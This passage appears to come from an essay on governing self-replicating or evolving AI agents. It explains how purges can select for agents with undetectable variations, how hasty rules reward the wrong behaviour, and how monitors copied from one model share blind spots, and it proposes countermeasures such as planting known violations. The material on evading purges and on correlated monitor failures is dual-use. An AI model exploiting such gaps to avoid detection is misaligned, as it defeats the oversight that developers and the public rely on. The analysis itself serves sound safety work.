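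A quick remedy can also select for agents that resist it. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control of evolving AI to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose one agent in 1,000 carries a variation that a purge can't detect, and each purge removes 99% of the others. The undetected agents make up 9% of the remaining population after the first purge and 91% after the second. Each purge adds 4.6 to their log odds, the same increase as going from 1% to 50% of the population. A developer that controls every copy can avoid this by withdrawing the entire version, but no one can do that with a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

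Hasty rules can reward the wrong thing, as Lo and Zhao's misguided evaluator did. If a government worried about electricity use taxed every token, it would push agents in the same direction as the market in which accuracy fell to 10%. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a good argument for acting before the danger is proven, but it helps less in choosing the measure, because a rushed rule may turn out not to be cost-effective.

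Monitors can also share errors with each other and with the agents they monitor. Two monitors that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but if both are copies of the same model, they miss the same 10%. If that model also runs the agents under review, a false belief such as "this supplier never has hidden fees" could affect the agents and both monitors.

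The market may even favour poor monitors, because companies choose which ones to buy and like those that rarely interrupt work. Cowen's argument about pleasing the buyer applies here too. A company could guard against this by planting known violations and buying the monitors that find them. It could also have people review a random sample of the cases that every monitor passed, which is slow but doesn't depend on the same model's judgment.
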